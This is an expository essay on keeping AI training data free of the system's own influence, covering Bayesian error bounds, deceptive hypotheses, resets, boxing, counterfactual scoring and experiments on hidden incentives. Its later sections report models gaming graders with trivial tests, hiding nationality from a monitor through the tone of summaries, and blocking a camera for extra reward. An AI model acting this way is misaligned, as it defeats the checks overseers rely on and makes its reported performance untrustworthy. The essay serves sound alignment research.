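# Episodic resets, boxing and counterfactual scoring: making training data independent of an AI's influence

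## Background: the guarantee for a passive predictor, and how influence over the data weakens it

A machine-learning system influences its own training data whenever its outputs change the events it later learns from. When a traffic-forecasting program marks a road as congested, drivers avoid that road, and the program then trains on the next day's records, which include the effect of its forecast. A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings can earn better ratings by changing what the users believe.

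AI safety researchers care about this loop because of a theorem about predictors outside it. If a Bayesian predictor only observes, and its predictions do not affect the outcomes (passive prediction), its total expected error has a fixed limit, even when some of its hypotheses are deceptive. When its outputs do change the data, the theorem remains true but covers much less. Three designs try to restore the lost coverage. Episodic resets return the environment to the same starting distribution before each episode, a block of steps whose rewards the system should maximise without regard to later blocks. Boxing seals the system off, physically or digitally, while it earns its reward. Counterfactual scoring grades only answers that nobody has read. A 2026 proposal trains on a fixed dataset instead.

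### The Bayesian mixture and its error bound

A hypothesis here is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next observation, given everything observed so far. A Bayesian mixture is a predictor whose forecast, written ξ, is a weighted average of many hypotheses' forecasts. Each hypothesis ν starts with a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights sum to one. After every observation, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one again. It uses these new weights, called posterior weights, for the next forecast. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* illustrates the task with a weather forecaster, who should announce a probability of rain close to the true one.

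The hypotheses can be of almost any kind. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) does not assume that observations are independent, that only the recent past matters or that the process stays the same over time. The substantial assumption is that the list of hypotheses contains the truth, μ, which is the process that generates the data. From here on, w without an argument is the prior weight of μ. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* makes the common choice of giving each hypothesis the weight 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If the shortest program for μ is 20 bits long, then w = 2^−20, or about one in a million. This is the running example, though describing anything as complicated as a person would take far more than 20 bits.

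The theorem measures error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the truth gives outcome a the probability μ(a) in some round, and the mixture gives it ξ(a), the error in that round is

Σ μ(a) · ln[μ(a)/ξ(a)], summed over the possible outcomes a.

The KL divergence is zero when the two forecasts agree, and it grows without limit as the mixture's probability for a possible outcome approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, if the true chance of rain is 0.9, a forecast of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.37 nats, and a forecast of about 0.42 gives half a nat.

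The proof of the bound takes a few lines. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence x is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of those terms is w times the probability that the truth gives it. So

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x), and therefore ln[μ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ ln(1/w), for every x that the truth allows.

The probability of a sequence is the product of its round-by-round probabilities, which means that the logarithm on the left splits into a sum over rounds. The expected value of each term, when the truth generates the data, is the expected KL error of that round. Hence

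expected total KL error over all rounds ≤ ln(1/w).

This is the mixture bound, which Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) prove in this way in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* and credit to Ray Solomonoff. The number of rounds is not on the right-hand side, so the bound covers an infinite future. With w = 2^−20, the bound is 20 × 0.693 = 13.9 nats. Each round with an error of 0.5 nat or more adds at least 0.5 nat to the total, so the expected number of such rounds over the whole future is at most about 28.

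The total in a single run can exceed its expected value. Lattimore and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total stays below e · ln(6/δ) · (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)). For the running example with δ = 0.01, this bound is about 333 nats. That is much more than the 13.9 nats for the expected total, but much less than the 1,386 nats obtained by dividing the expected total by δ. They also show that this bound is close to the best possible.

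A second fact concerns the weight of the truth itself. Even data that the truth generates will sometimes favour a rival. By Bayes' rule the posterior weight of the truth after data x is w · μ(x)/ξ(x). Its inverse changes in the next round by the factor ξ(a)/μ(a), and the expected value of that factor, when μ generates a, is

Σ μ(a) · ξ(a)/μ(a) = Σ ξ(a) = 1.

The factor averages exactly one, or less than one if the mixture allows outcomes that the truth rules out. The inverse weight is therefore a martingale in the first case, meaning that it neither rises nor falls on average, and a supermartingale in the second. By Jean Ville's 1939 inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. In the running example, the chance that the true hypothesis ever drops to a hundredth of its prior weight is at most 1%, however small that prior weight is.

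### Deceptive hypotheses

A deceptive hypothesis predicts accurately until a deviation would serve some outcome, and then deviates. The worry is that a rule that outputs probabilities can predict well because it contains a goal-directed reasoner, which predicts accurately to serve its own goals. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls the general pattern a "treacherous turn", in which a learned component performs well during training and competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment.

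Until a deceptive hypothesis first deviates, it makes the same forecasts as the true one, so data can't distinguish them and the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. The mixture bound still caps the total divergence, in expected nats, between the mixture's forecasts and the truth, which limits how far deviations can pull the forecasts away in total. But the bound doesn't weight errors by their stakes, so all 13.9 nats could fall on the rounds that matter most.

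It also matters a great deal that the predictor is a mixture. Many practical systems run one model, which is closer to following the heaviest hypothesis alone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that error bounds are typically of order ln(1/w) for the mixture and 1/w for the heaviest hypothesis. For example, suppose N hypotheses have equal weight and one is true, and each false one is certain of the wrong outcome in exactly one round, a different round for each. In the worst case, a predictor that follows the heaviest hypothesis follows each false one in its bad round and makes N − 1 mistakes. With k hypotheses left, the mixture gives the right outcome probability (k − 1)/k, so its log losses over all the rounds add up to exactly ln N. For N = 2^20, the first predictor can make about a million mistakes, while the mixture's total loss is about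 13.9 nats.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Michael Cohen discussed how realistic this case is in response to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post introducing the imitation-learning paper. Christiano described a similar family of hypotheses, which would force a cautious system to ask a human for help in all N rounds. Cohen found it far-fetched. He argued that the very first observation would normally eliminate at least half of the false hypotheses that outweigh the truth, and that the number of errors stays logarithmic as long as this continues. He granted that the process may end with a set of hypotheses that can all predict well, some of them treacherous. The result then depends on the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' prior weight to that of the truth. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. Nobody in the exchange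 could compute it, and it is hard to see what would have settled a disagreement about priors for programs no one has written down.

### One forecast, with and without a reaction

Two hypotheses are enough to show the effect of influence. In this example, the deceptive hypothesis has a weight of 0.75 and the honest one 0.25, so the odds are 3:1, and the system announces the forecast of whichever has more weight.

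The first example is a rain forecast. The deceptive hypothesis gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.1, and the honest hypothesis, which is true, gives it 0.9. The system announces 0.1, but the weather does not depend on the announcement, so it rains with probability 0.9. If it rains, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, and they fall from 3:1 to 1:3. The honest hypothesis then has more weight and supplies the next forecast. If it stays dry, which happens with probability 0.1, the odds rise to 27:1. The inverse weight of the truth starts at 4 and becomes 4/3 with probability 0.9 or 28 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is therefore 1.2 + 2.8 = 4, the same as its starting value, which is the martingale property.

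The announcement of 0.1 had an error of 1.76 nats, which exceeds the bound of ln(1/0.25) = 1.39 nats on total error over all time. This does not contradict the bound, which applies to the mixture's own forecasts. The mixture forecast 0.3, with an error of 0.79 nats.

Now suppose the system forecasts whether a bank will still be open on Friday, and the bank's depositors read the forecast. If the system announces 0.9, they leave their money in the bank and the chance is 0.9. If it announces 0.1, they withdraw their money and the chance falls to 0.1. A forecast that changes the chance of what it predicts is called a performative prediction. The true hypothesis has to include the depositors' reaction, so once the system has announced 0.1, the true hypothesis also gives 0.1. This matches the deceptive hypothesis, so the odds between the two stay at 3:1 whether or not the bank opens, and they will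 still be 3:1 for the next bank. The error in nats is zero because the announced number was correct. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are self-consistent forecasts, so the bank's chance of staying open depends on which one the system picks.

The problem is worse if the honest hypothesis ignores the depositors' reaction and still gives a probability of 0.9 that the bank opens. With probability 0.9 the bank fails to open, which raises the odds in favour of the deceptive hypothesis from 3:1 to 27:1. A second closed bank raises them to 243:1. The deceptive hypothesis gains because it accurately predicts the data that the announcements produce. The martingale property protects only a true hypothesis, so it doesn't protect an honest one that overlooks the depositors' reaction.

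### What still holds when the system acts

For a system that acts, a hypothesis is a world-model, which gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the past and the action taken. A policy is the rule by which the system picks actions from the history. A policy and a world-model together give a probability to every possible history, so one can repeat the derivation above by fixing the policy and mixing over the world-models. The action probabilities are the same under every world-model and cancel. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that the posterior weights depend on the policy only through the history it produces.

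So the mixture bound still holds on-policy for any policy, meaning that the expected total error is at most ln(1/w) on the histories that the system's own behaviour produces. The bound also covers the announcing system in the bank example, as long as the true world-model, which includes the depositors, is on the list.

The martingale property also holds for acting systems, and proofs about them rely on it. The same paper uses a version that holds for every policy, in which the chance that a rival world-model repeatedly returns to more than c times its starting odds against the truth is at most 1/c. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use it for an imitator, a system that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. Their imitator keeps a set of hypotheses about the demonstrator. A hypothesis belongs to the set while its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier ones. The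 imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act. The true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. With w = 2^−20 and α = 2^−27, the chance of ever losing it is below 0.8%.

The assumption that the true world-model is on the list is stronger here than it was for the weather. The list must now contain a correct account of how the world reacts to the system, and if other people or programs are trying to predict the system, that account must include their predictions. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study predictors whose hypotheses describe a whole universe that includes the predictor and its future actions. They find that the predictions still converge to the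 truth if the actual universe is among the hypotheses, a condition called "grain of truth". The condition is hard to meet. Their construction relies on reflective oracles, which no real system has. These are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle.

### What the bound no longer covers

An on-policy guarantee does not cover predictions about actions the system never takes. If two world-models agree on everything that happens under the system's present behaviour, no observation can distinguish them while that behaviour stays the same, even if they disagree about everything else. In the bank example, a system that always announces 0.1 never collects evidence about what follows an announcement of 0.9, so a world-model that is wrong on that point keeps its weight indefinitely.

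Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, show that their agent's predictions about a policy other than its own become accurate if, from certain moments on, the agent keeps giving every action at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other policy gives it. For example, an agent that keeps trying the alternative at least one time in a hundred will learn what it leads to, but the guarantee no longer applies if it stops trying. Some mistakes are irreversible in the environments they consider, so the agent can't try everything. Instead, it lets a trusted mentor choose some of its actions and learns from the results.

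This gap matters when one system predicts and another optimises. A common safeguard in reinforcement learning penalises a system for straying from a predictive model of trusted behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, show that this safeguard becomes unreliable when the predictive model is Bayesian and the optimiser is advanced. In a novel situation, the model lacks the data to rule out actions that the trusted person would never take, so it must assign them some probability. According to the paper, the optimiser can then exploit or amplify that probability. Even if the model predicted the trusted person almost perfectly on all its training data, that accuracy may not carry over to the different histories that the optimiser produces. The empirical evidence is thinner. A fine-tuning experiment on a language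 model suggested that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice, but the systems of the time were too weak to show the failure in its exact form.

A single action can also ruin everything that follows it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda compare a driving program that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. The mixture bound does not distinguish between them, because it limits only prediction error, and a ruined world can be easy to predict. If some action in the first round leaves every later observation blank, those observations are very easy to predict, and the total error over all time may be far below 13.9 nats.

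The theory of online learning has a precise way to put this complaint. It describes learning as a repeated game in which the learner makes a move, an opponent determines the loss, and the learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best alternative in some comparison class. The mixture bound is a regret bound in this sense. Taking logarithms of ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x) gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ν(x) + ln(1/w(ν)),

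so on any data x the mixture's logarithmic loss exceeds that of hypothesis ν by at most ln(1/w(ν)). Both losses refer to the same data, the data that actually came in.

Ordinary regret is the right comparison when the opponent is oblivious, like the weather, meaning that the loss in each round depends only on the current move. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that it is flawed when the opponent is adaptive and takes the learner's earlier moves into account. It then compares the learner with a player who makes other moves while the opponent keeps reacting to the learner's real ones, and no such player could exist. Worse, a learner can achieve low regret by repeating a move after which all moves lose equally, since this only makes the alternatives look bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation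 for ordinary regret against an adaptive opponent.

Arora and colleagues propose using policy regret instead. This is the learner's loss minus the loss it would have had if it had played the best alternative from the beginning, with the opponent reacting to that alternative. They prove that no learner can always keep policy regret small, using an opponent who remembers only the first move. If that move was y, the learner loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise it never loses anything. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that opens with y half the time loses about 500 on average. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all moves would have done equally well in each round, but its policy regret is about 500. An opponent of this type exists for every learner, because every learner must open with some move.

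In the bank example, the forecast of 0.1 has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.33 nats after it is announced. A forecast of 0.9 would have lost 2.08 nats on the same outcomes. By ordinary regret the pessimistic announcement was better by 1.76 nats, and a training process that selects for low loss would favour it. The two forecasts have equal policy regret, because announcing 0.9 would have kept nine banks in ten open and would also have lost 0.33 nats. Policy regret therefore removes a spurious reason to prefer the harmful forecast, but it gives no reason to avoid it, because it doesn't take into account how many banks close.

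If an opponent has limited memory, so that the loss depends only on the current move and the last m moves before it, the learner can hold each move fixed for a batch of more than m rounds and learn from the batch's average loss. Arora and colleagues show that this turns an ordinary regret guarantee into one about policy regret, though the bound is weaker. For a choice among a fixed number of moves, where the learner sees only the loss of the move it made, the bound grows like T^(2/3) instead of the square root of T, where T is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this raises the bound from 1,000 to 10,000. The result requires that earlier moves stop affecting the loss after m rounds, and resetting the environment is one way to ensure this.

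### Three paths of influence

A system's answers influence its training data along three paths. In this diagram, a round consists of one question, one answer and, if someone scores it, one outcome.

```
answer --- outcome path --------> outcome ----+
  |                                           +--> score --> training data
  +------- grader path ---------> grader -----+
  |
  +------- later-episode path --> state of the world --> later episodes


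|


+--> training data
```

On the outcome path, an answer affects the event it is about within the same round, as with the bank. On the later-episode path, what the system does in one episode affects the starting conditions of later episodes, as with the opponent who remembers the first move and the driver with one car. On the grader path, the answer changes the score without changing the event, for example by persuading the person who grades it or tampering with the machine that records the grade.

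Resets are meant to stop what a system does in one episode from affecting the data it learns from in later ones. They succeed if the environment returns to the same starting distribution each time. Within an episode, the system can still influence its data by affecting the outcome or the grader.

Boxing is meant to prevent an AI's answer from changing the outside world in a way that then affects the current episode's reward. In the design of Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, a human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer and types in the rewards, and opening the door ends the episode. The grader path remains inside the room, because the system can still influence the operator directly. The later-episode path also remains, because the operator eventually leaves, but the system has no motive to use it because it maximises only the current episode's reward.

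Counterfactual scoring is meant to block the outcome path. In some rounds, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from all readers and sends it to an automatic grader, and only these rounds count for training. Depositors never see the forecast in these rounds, so they cannot react to it. The grader path is limited to the answer's effect on the automatic grader. In the other rounds, people read the answers and act on them, and the effects carry over into later scored rounds.

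A fixed dataset removes all three arrows for the data it contains, because its records are older than any answer the system gives. Using a fixed dataset is one way towards consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of deploying a predictor are never used to reward, rank or select it. The arrows return if anyone later adds records of a world that the deployed system has changed, or chooses among trained predictors based on what happened when people used them.

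## Resetting the environment after each episode

A driving program that crashes in a simulator starts its next run with an intact car on the same stretch of road, and nothing from the crash carries over into later data.

Developers use "reset" to mean restoring the environment's state, ending the reward horizon (so that rewards after a certain step don't count towards what the system should maximise), or clearing the learner's memory. From here on, "reset" has only the first meaning. Each of these operations can happen without the others. When a chess program starts a new game, the pieces return to their starting squares and the last result no longer counts, but the program keeps what it has learnt. When a chatbot starts a new conversation, it may have no record of the previous one, but the user still remembers it. The sealed-room agent of Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter has a reward horizon of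 one episode, but nobody restores the world around it.

Clearing a Bayesian mixture's memory returns all its weights to the prior. If this happens after every episode, the predictor may have to relearn the same things each time, with a loss of up to ln(1/w) nats per episode. In the running example, with w = 2^−20, the bound for 1,000 episodes rises from 13.9 nats to about 13,900.

### The mixture bound for whole episodes

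The mixture bound applies to episodes as easily as to single steps. Fix the system's policy, and let x be everything the system observes in one episode, including its rewards. The error for that episode is the expected value of

ln[μ(x | past)/ξ(x | past)],

where the truth μ generates x and the past covers all earlier episodes. The logarithm again splits into one term per step, so the errors of all episodes add up to the same total as the errors of all steps. Hence

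expected total KL error over all episodes ≤ ln(1/w).

In the running example, the limit of about 28 expected errors of half a nat or more now applies to whole episodes, however many steps they have.

The bound also limits errors in predicted reward. By Pinsker's inequality, if the error for an episode is d nats, the mixture's probability for any event in that episode is within √(d/2) of the true one, or within 0.1 when d = 0.02. If an episode has 20 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the mixture's forecast of the total reward is then off by at most 2. The expected number of episodes with an error above 0.02 nats is at most 13.9/0.02, or about 690. As before, these limits apply only to the policy that the system actually follows.

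The bound holds without resets, even if the true world-model includes effects that carry over between episodes, such as a crash in one episode leaving a wreck on the road in the next. Resets help only indirectly. If every episode starts afresh, a hypothesis doesn't have to describe how each episode affects later ones, so the true hypothesis may be shorter and have more prior weight. If describing those effects would have taken another 10 bits, the reset lowers the bound by 6.9 nats.

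### A trap with and without resets

A reset changes how much the system can lose while it learns. Consider an environment that is either working or broken. While it is working, the learner can pull a left or a right lever. One lever gives a reward of 1 and leaves the environment working. The other gives no reward and breaks the environment, which then never gives a reward again. The learner assigns a probability of one half to each lever being the one that gives the reward.

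Over 10,000 steps, the best policy earns 10,000. Suppose a learner pulls the left lever first with probability p. On average it earns at most 10,000 × p if the left lever is the good one, and at most 10,000 × (1 − p) if the right lever is. These figures add to 10,000, so in at least one case the learner earns, on average, at least 5,000 less than the best policy. No learning method can avoid this, because the first pull comes before any evidence.

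If a reset restores the working state every 20 steps, a learner that breaks the environment waits for the reset and pulls the other lever from then on. It loses at most 20 in total, and 10 on average.

The prediction errors are the same with and without resets. The mixture assigns probability one half to whatever follows the first pull, an error of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. That outcome identifies the levers, so the mixture makes no more errors. Its total error exactly equals the bound for w = 1/2, even if the learner lost everything on the first pull.

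Resets also let the learner collect evidence about policies it doesn't normally follow. In the bank example, a system that always announced 0.1 never learned what would happen if it announced 0.9. In a simulation that restores the same depositors every morning, it can announce each number in 1,000 episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, for each announcement, there is a more than 98% chance that the share of episodes in which the bank stays open will be within 0.05 of the true probability.

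Resetting also makes ordinary regret meaningful again. If each move is the choice of a policy for a whole episode, any policy would earn the same return on average whatever the learner had done in earlier episodes, so ordinary regret and policy regret coincide.

### Posterior sampling

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, prove a regret bound for a learner of this kind. They model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has S states and A actions, and the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each episode lasts τ steps and starts from the same distribution over states. The learner begins with a prior over MDPs and repeats four steps:

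1. Draw one MDP at random from the current posterior.
2. Compute the policy that would be best in that MDP.
3. Follow this policy for one episode.
4. Update the posterior with the data from the episode.

The random draw takes care of exploration, because the learner tries each policy with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. The regret for an episode is the expected return of the truly best policy minus that of the policy the learner followed, both from the same starting distribution. After T steps,

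expected total regret = O(τ · S · √(A · T · ln(SAT))),

where O(…) leaves out a constant factor.

The proof expresses regret as prediction error. At the start of an episode, the drawn MDP and the true one have the same probability distribution, given the data, so the best achievable return is the same in both on average. The proof can therefore replace the unknown best return in the true MDP with the best return in the drawn one. Regret then becomes, on average, the difference between the return of the learner's policy in the drawn MDP and its return in the true one. Because the learner actually follows this policy, the data it collects reduce the error.

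After n visits to a given state and action, the uncertainty about what follows is of order 1/√n. These uncertainties sum to at most about 2√n over the n visits, and to order √(SAT) over all S × A state-action pairs. Estimating the probabilities of S possible next states contributes another factor of √S. The factor τ appears because an error in one step can distort the forecast for the rest of the episode.

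Ignoring the logarithm, the average regret per step falls like 1/√T, so the learner needs four times as many steps to halve it. The formula is very loose for small problems. With 6 states, 2 actions, 20 steps per episode and a constant factor of one, it exceeds the largest possible regret until about 446,000 steps, or about 22,000 episodes. In practice the method learnt much faster. Osband and colleagues tested it on RiverSwim, an environment of this size in which a swimmer can drift left to a small reward or swim right against the current to a large one. Total regret over 10,000 steps was about 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2, an older method that explores by assuming the best about whatever it hasn't tried.

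The theorem bounds expected regret, averaged over the prior, so it covers likely environments much better than unlikely ones. An environment with prior weight w contributes only w times its regret to the average, so its own regret could be 1/w times the bound. With w = 2^−20, that is a factor of about a million, whereas the mixture bound grows only with ln(1/w). Since the bound on average regret per step falls like 1/√T, offsetting a factor of a million takes about 10^12 times as many steps. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Dann, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) addresses part of this problem. Under suitable conditions, its version of posterior sampling has worst-case guarantees that match the best known results for methods based on optimism, and it also covers more general episodic problems.

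Regret bounds without resets exist, but they need an assumption that rules out traps. UCRL2 has a bound of the same form with the diameter D in place of τ. The diameter is the average time the quickest route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. In the lever example, no route leads from broken back to working, so D is infinite and the bound is useless. RiverSwim has no trap because the swimmer can always go back. Posterior sampling without resets had a regret of about 106 there, not much worse than with resets.

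Osband and colleagues also mention that, even without resets, one can bound the regret against all policies that work within τ steps. In the lever example, such a bound must compare policies from the learner's current state, so it can't compare the learner with someone who pulled the right lever at the start.

### What a reset leaves in place

A reset limits how long damage lasts, but only if it can undo that damage. If the driving program controls a real car, replacing the car after each crash does not undo a pedestrian's injuries.

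A reset restores only what its designers count as part of the state. Restoring a simulator may mean reloading one program's memory, in which case log files on another machine carry over, and so do the opinions of people who rate the runs. An agent may be able to use these to pass messages between supposedly separate runs. The starting distribution then depends on earlier behaviour, so the proof for posterior sampling no longer applies. If lasting changes reduce the available reward in every later episode by even 1%, the loss grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds any bound that grows like √T.

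### Whether episodic training produces systems that ignore later episodes

With a perfect reset, a system that aims for high rewards in later episodes cannot act on that aim. It behaves like a system that cares only about the current episode, so the two cannot be told apart from training data. Their behavior can differ only if the reset is incomplete and actions in one episode can affect later ones.

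One of the open problems of question-answering systems that Wei Dai (2019) listed in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* is that training may not produce a model that tries to do well only in the current episode. Commenters discussed which training methods would fail in this way.

A commenter named Ofer described a simple learning algorithm that replaces all of a model's parameters with random ones if the model fails at its task in an episode, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Each decision depends only on the latest episode, yet in the long run the algorithm favours models that set themselves up to succeed later. For example, suppose that one random model in 100 never fails, because it uses part of each episode to make the next task easy, and that the others fail in one episode out of ten. On average, the algorithm tries 99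 of the others before reaching one that never fails, and each lasts about 10 episodes. After roughly 990 episodes, it has a model that influences its own future tasks, and it never replaces that model.

Dai replied that ordinary gradient descent seems to work differently. After episode k it changes the parameters θ by the rule

θ ← θ − η · ∂L(θ, s)/∂θ,

where L is the loss in that episode, s is the state in which the episode started and η is the step size. The model's behaviour may also have changed the starting state of episode k + 1, but the rule has no term for that effect. If making the next task easier raises the loss now, the update works against it. If it costs nothing now, the update neither encourages nor discourages it. Ofer agreed and withdrew his argument for gradient descent, but thought it still applied to evolutionary algorithms.

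Paul Christiano said that he wouldn't call Ofer's algorithm episodic, since it optimises total performance and ignores the boundaries between episodes. Dai found this hard to see from the algorithm itself and asked for a general test. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether a training method makes a policy more likely if that policy leads to high rewards in future episodes. Ofer's algorithm clearly does, because any policy that survives for long under it must lead to such rewards. He said that most methods in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising the reward of each episode.

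That determines what the training method rewards, but the trained model might still have a different goal. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought this quite plausible, because models with goals about the future might be simpler or easier for training to find. Dai doubted it. He argued that a model probably has parameters that control how far ahead it looks, and that gradient descent would adjust them until the model looked no further than the current episode.

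Hubinger answered that reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards from step to step within an episode, but has no discount factor between episodes that training could reduce to zero. If the boundary between episodes is messy, as it would be for a system acting in the real world, he expected the model to naturally generalise by applying its usual discounting beyond the boundary. Dai suggested setting the discount factor within episodes to zero as well, so that the model never learns to look ahead.

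Dai's argument is convincing where looking ahead raises the current loss. It is much weaker where a good reset makes looking past the episode boundary pointless during training, because the loss is then the same whether or not the system does so. Rubi and Johannes, who studied AI systems that only answer questions, reach a similar view. They find it plausible that many training procedures produce systems that treat each prediction in isolation, but say nobody can guarantee it.

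### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested several training methods on tasks where a learner can do better by changing its own future data. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. Their tests use a one-step reward horizon and never reset the environment, so they show whether the short horizon alone keeps the incentive hidden.

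In one test, the learner forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. If it forecasts above 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other is not random in the next step. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next forecast easier.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

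| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5, but a learner that considers only the current reward should defect. Defection is the desired behaviour in this test, so a learner that mostly cooperates fails.

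Plain gradient-based learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Large populations with short intervals between replacements often failed, although each learner still trained only on its immediate reward.

An example with five learners shows how this can happen even if selection uses only the rewards from a single step. Suppose they all cooperate and one of them switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so the selection step replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of it. In the next step the original defector earns −0.5, because its previous move was a defection. The new copy also earns 0.5 once and then −0.5. From then on the cooperators have the highest rewards, and if each selection replaces the worst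 learner with a copy of the best, all five are cooperating again after five selections. A learner's present reward depends partly on its earlier actions, so selecting for high present reward also favors learners whose earlier actions prepared for it.

To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that whatever one learner does to improve the next step benefits a different learner. The method does not reset the environment. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was a population of 10 with a selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

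Krueger and colleagues also found failures without selection among learners. They tried Q-learning, which keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. Although it counted only immediate rewards and there was no population, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. In those runs, the averages for both actions stayed around −0.07. A period of defection starts with a reward of 0.5 but continues at −0.5, which pulls the average for defection back down and returns the learner to cooperating. This cycle continued in some runs even after 50,000 steps. It occurred only from a special starting point, without which Q-learning always ended up defecting, and context swapping prevented it completely.

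This qualifies Christiano's point about convergence. The usual proof for this type of Q-learning assumes that the learner observes the state of the environment. In the test, the learner doesn't observe its own previous move, which is what carries over from one step to the next. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore the future when its past behaviour affects the environment in ways it can't observe.

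A third experiment simulated news recommendation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The simulation was built so that showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders responded to the incentive. Context swapping didn't help. The copies of the environment drifted apart, so what a recommender had learnt in one was less useful in another.

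### Shorter horizons with an overseer's approval

A reset does nothing about influence within an episode, but a shorter reward horizon can. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this approach at Google DeepMind. Their concern is multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward for an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise its immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, maximises

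immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. In practice, training splits each recorded episode into episodes of one step. The system can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer recognises the value of each step in advance.

In the first of three environments, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. An automatic grader checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA used the same graders and produced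 lower measured reward but better code.

In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application, a monitor penalises any mention of nationality, and the model then decides from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicts the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training exceeded this limit with almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learnt to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, and to base its decision on the tone. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference.

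The monitor contributed little to the concealment. In one run the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. The experimenters think the model did this because it already tended to avoid the subject before training.

The third environment is a small grid in which the system should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. A system that plans far enough ahead can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, which earns a reward of 2 instead of 1, before a small penalty for each step. Systems trained with MONA learnt the intended behaviour, while those trained with longer horizons learnt to block the camera. In a variant where the system always blocked the camera at the start of training, MONA removed this behaviour.

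The approval has to be based on foresight. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on results, using the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The system soon learnt to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and decisions depended on nationality again. Even when approval is based on foresight, training can still reward the system for misleading the overseer about a single step, and MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that simply lists the expected answers.

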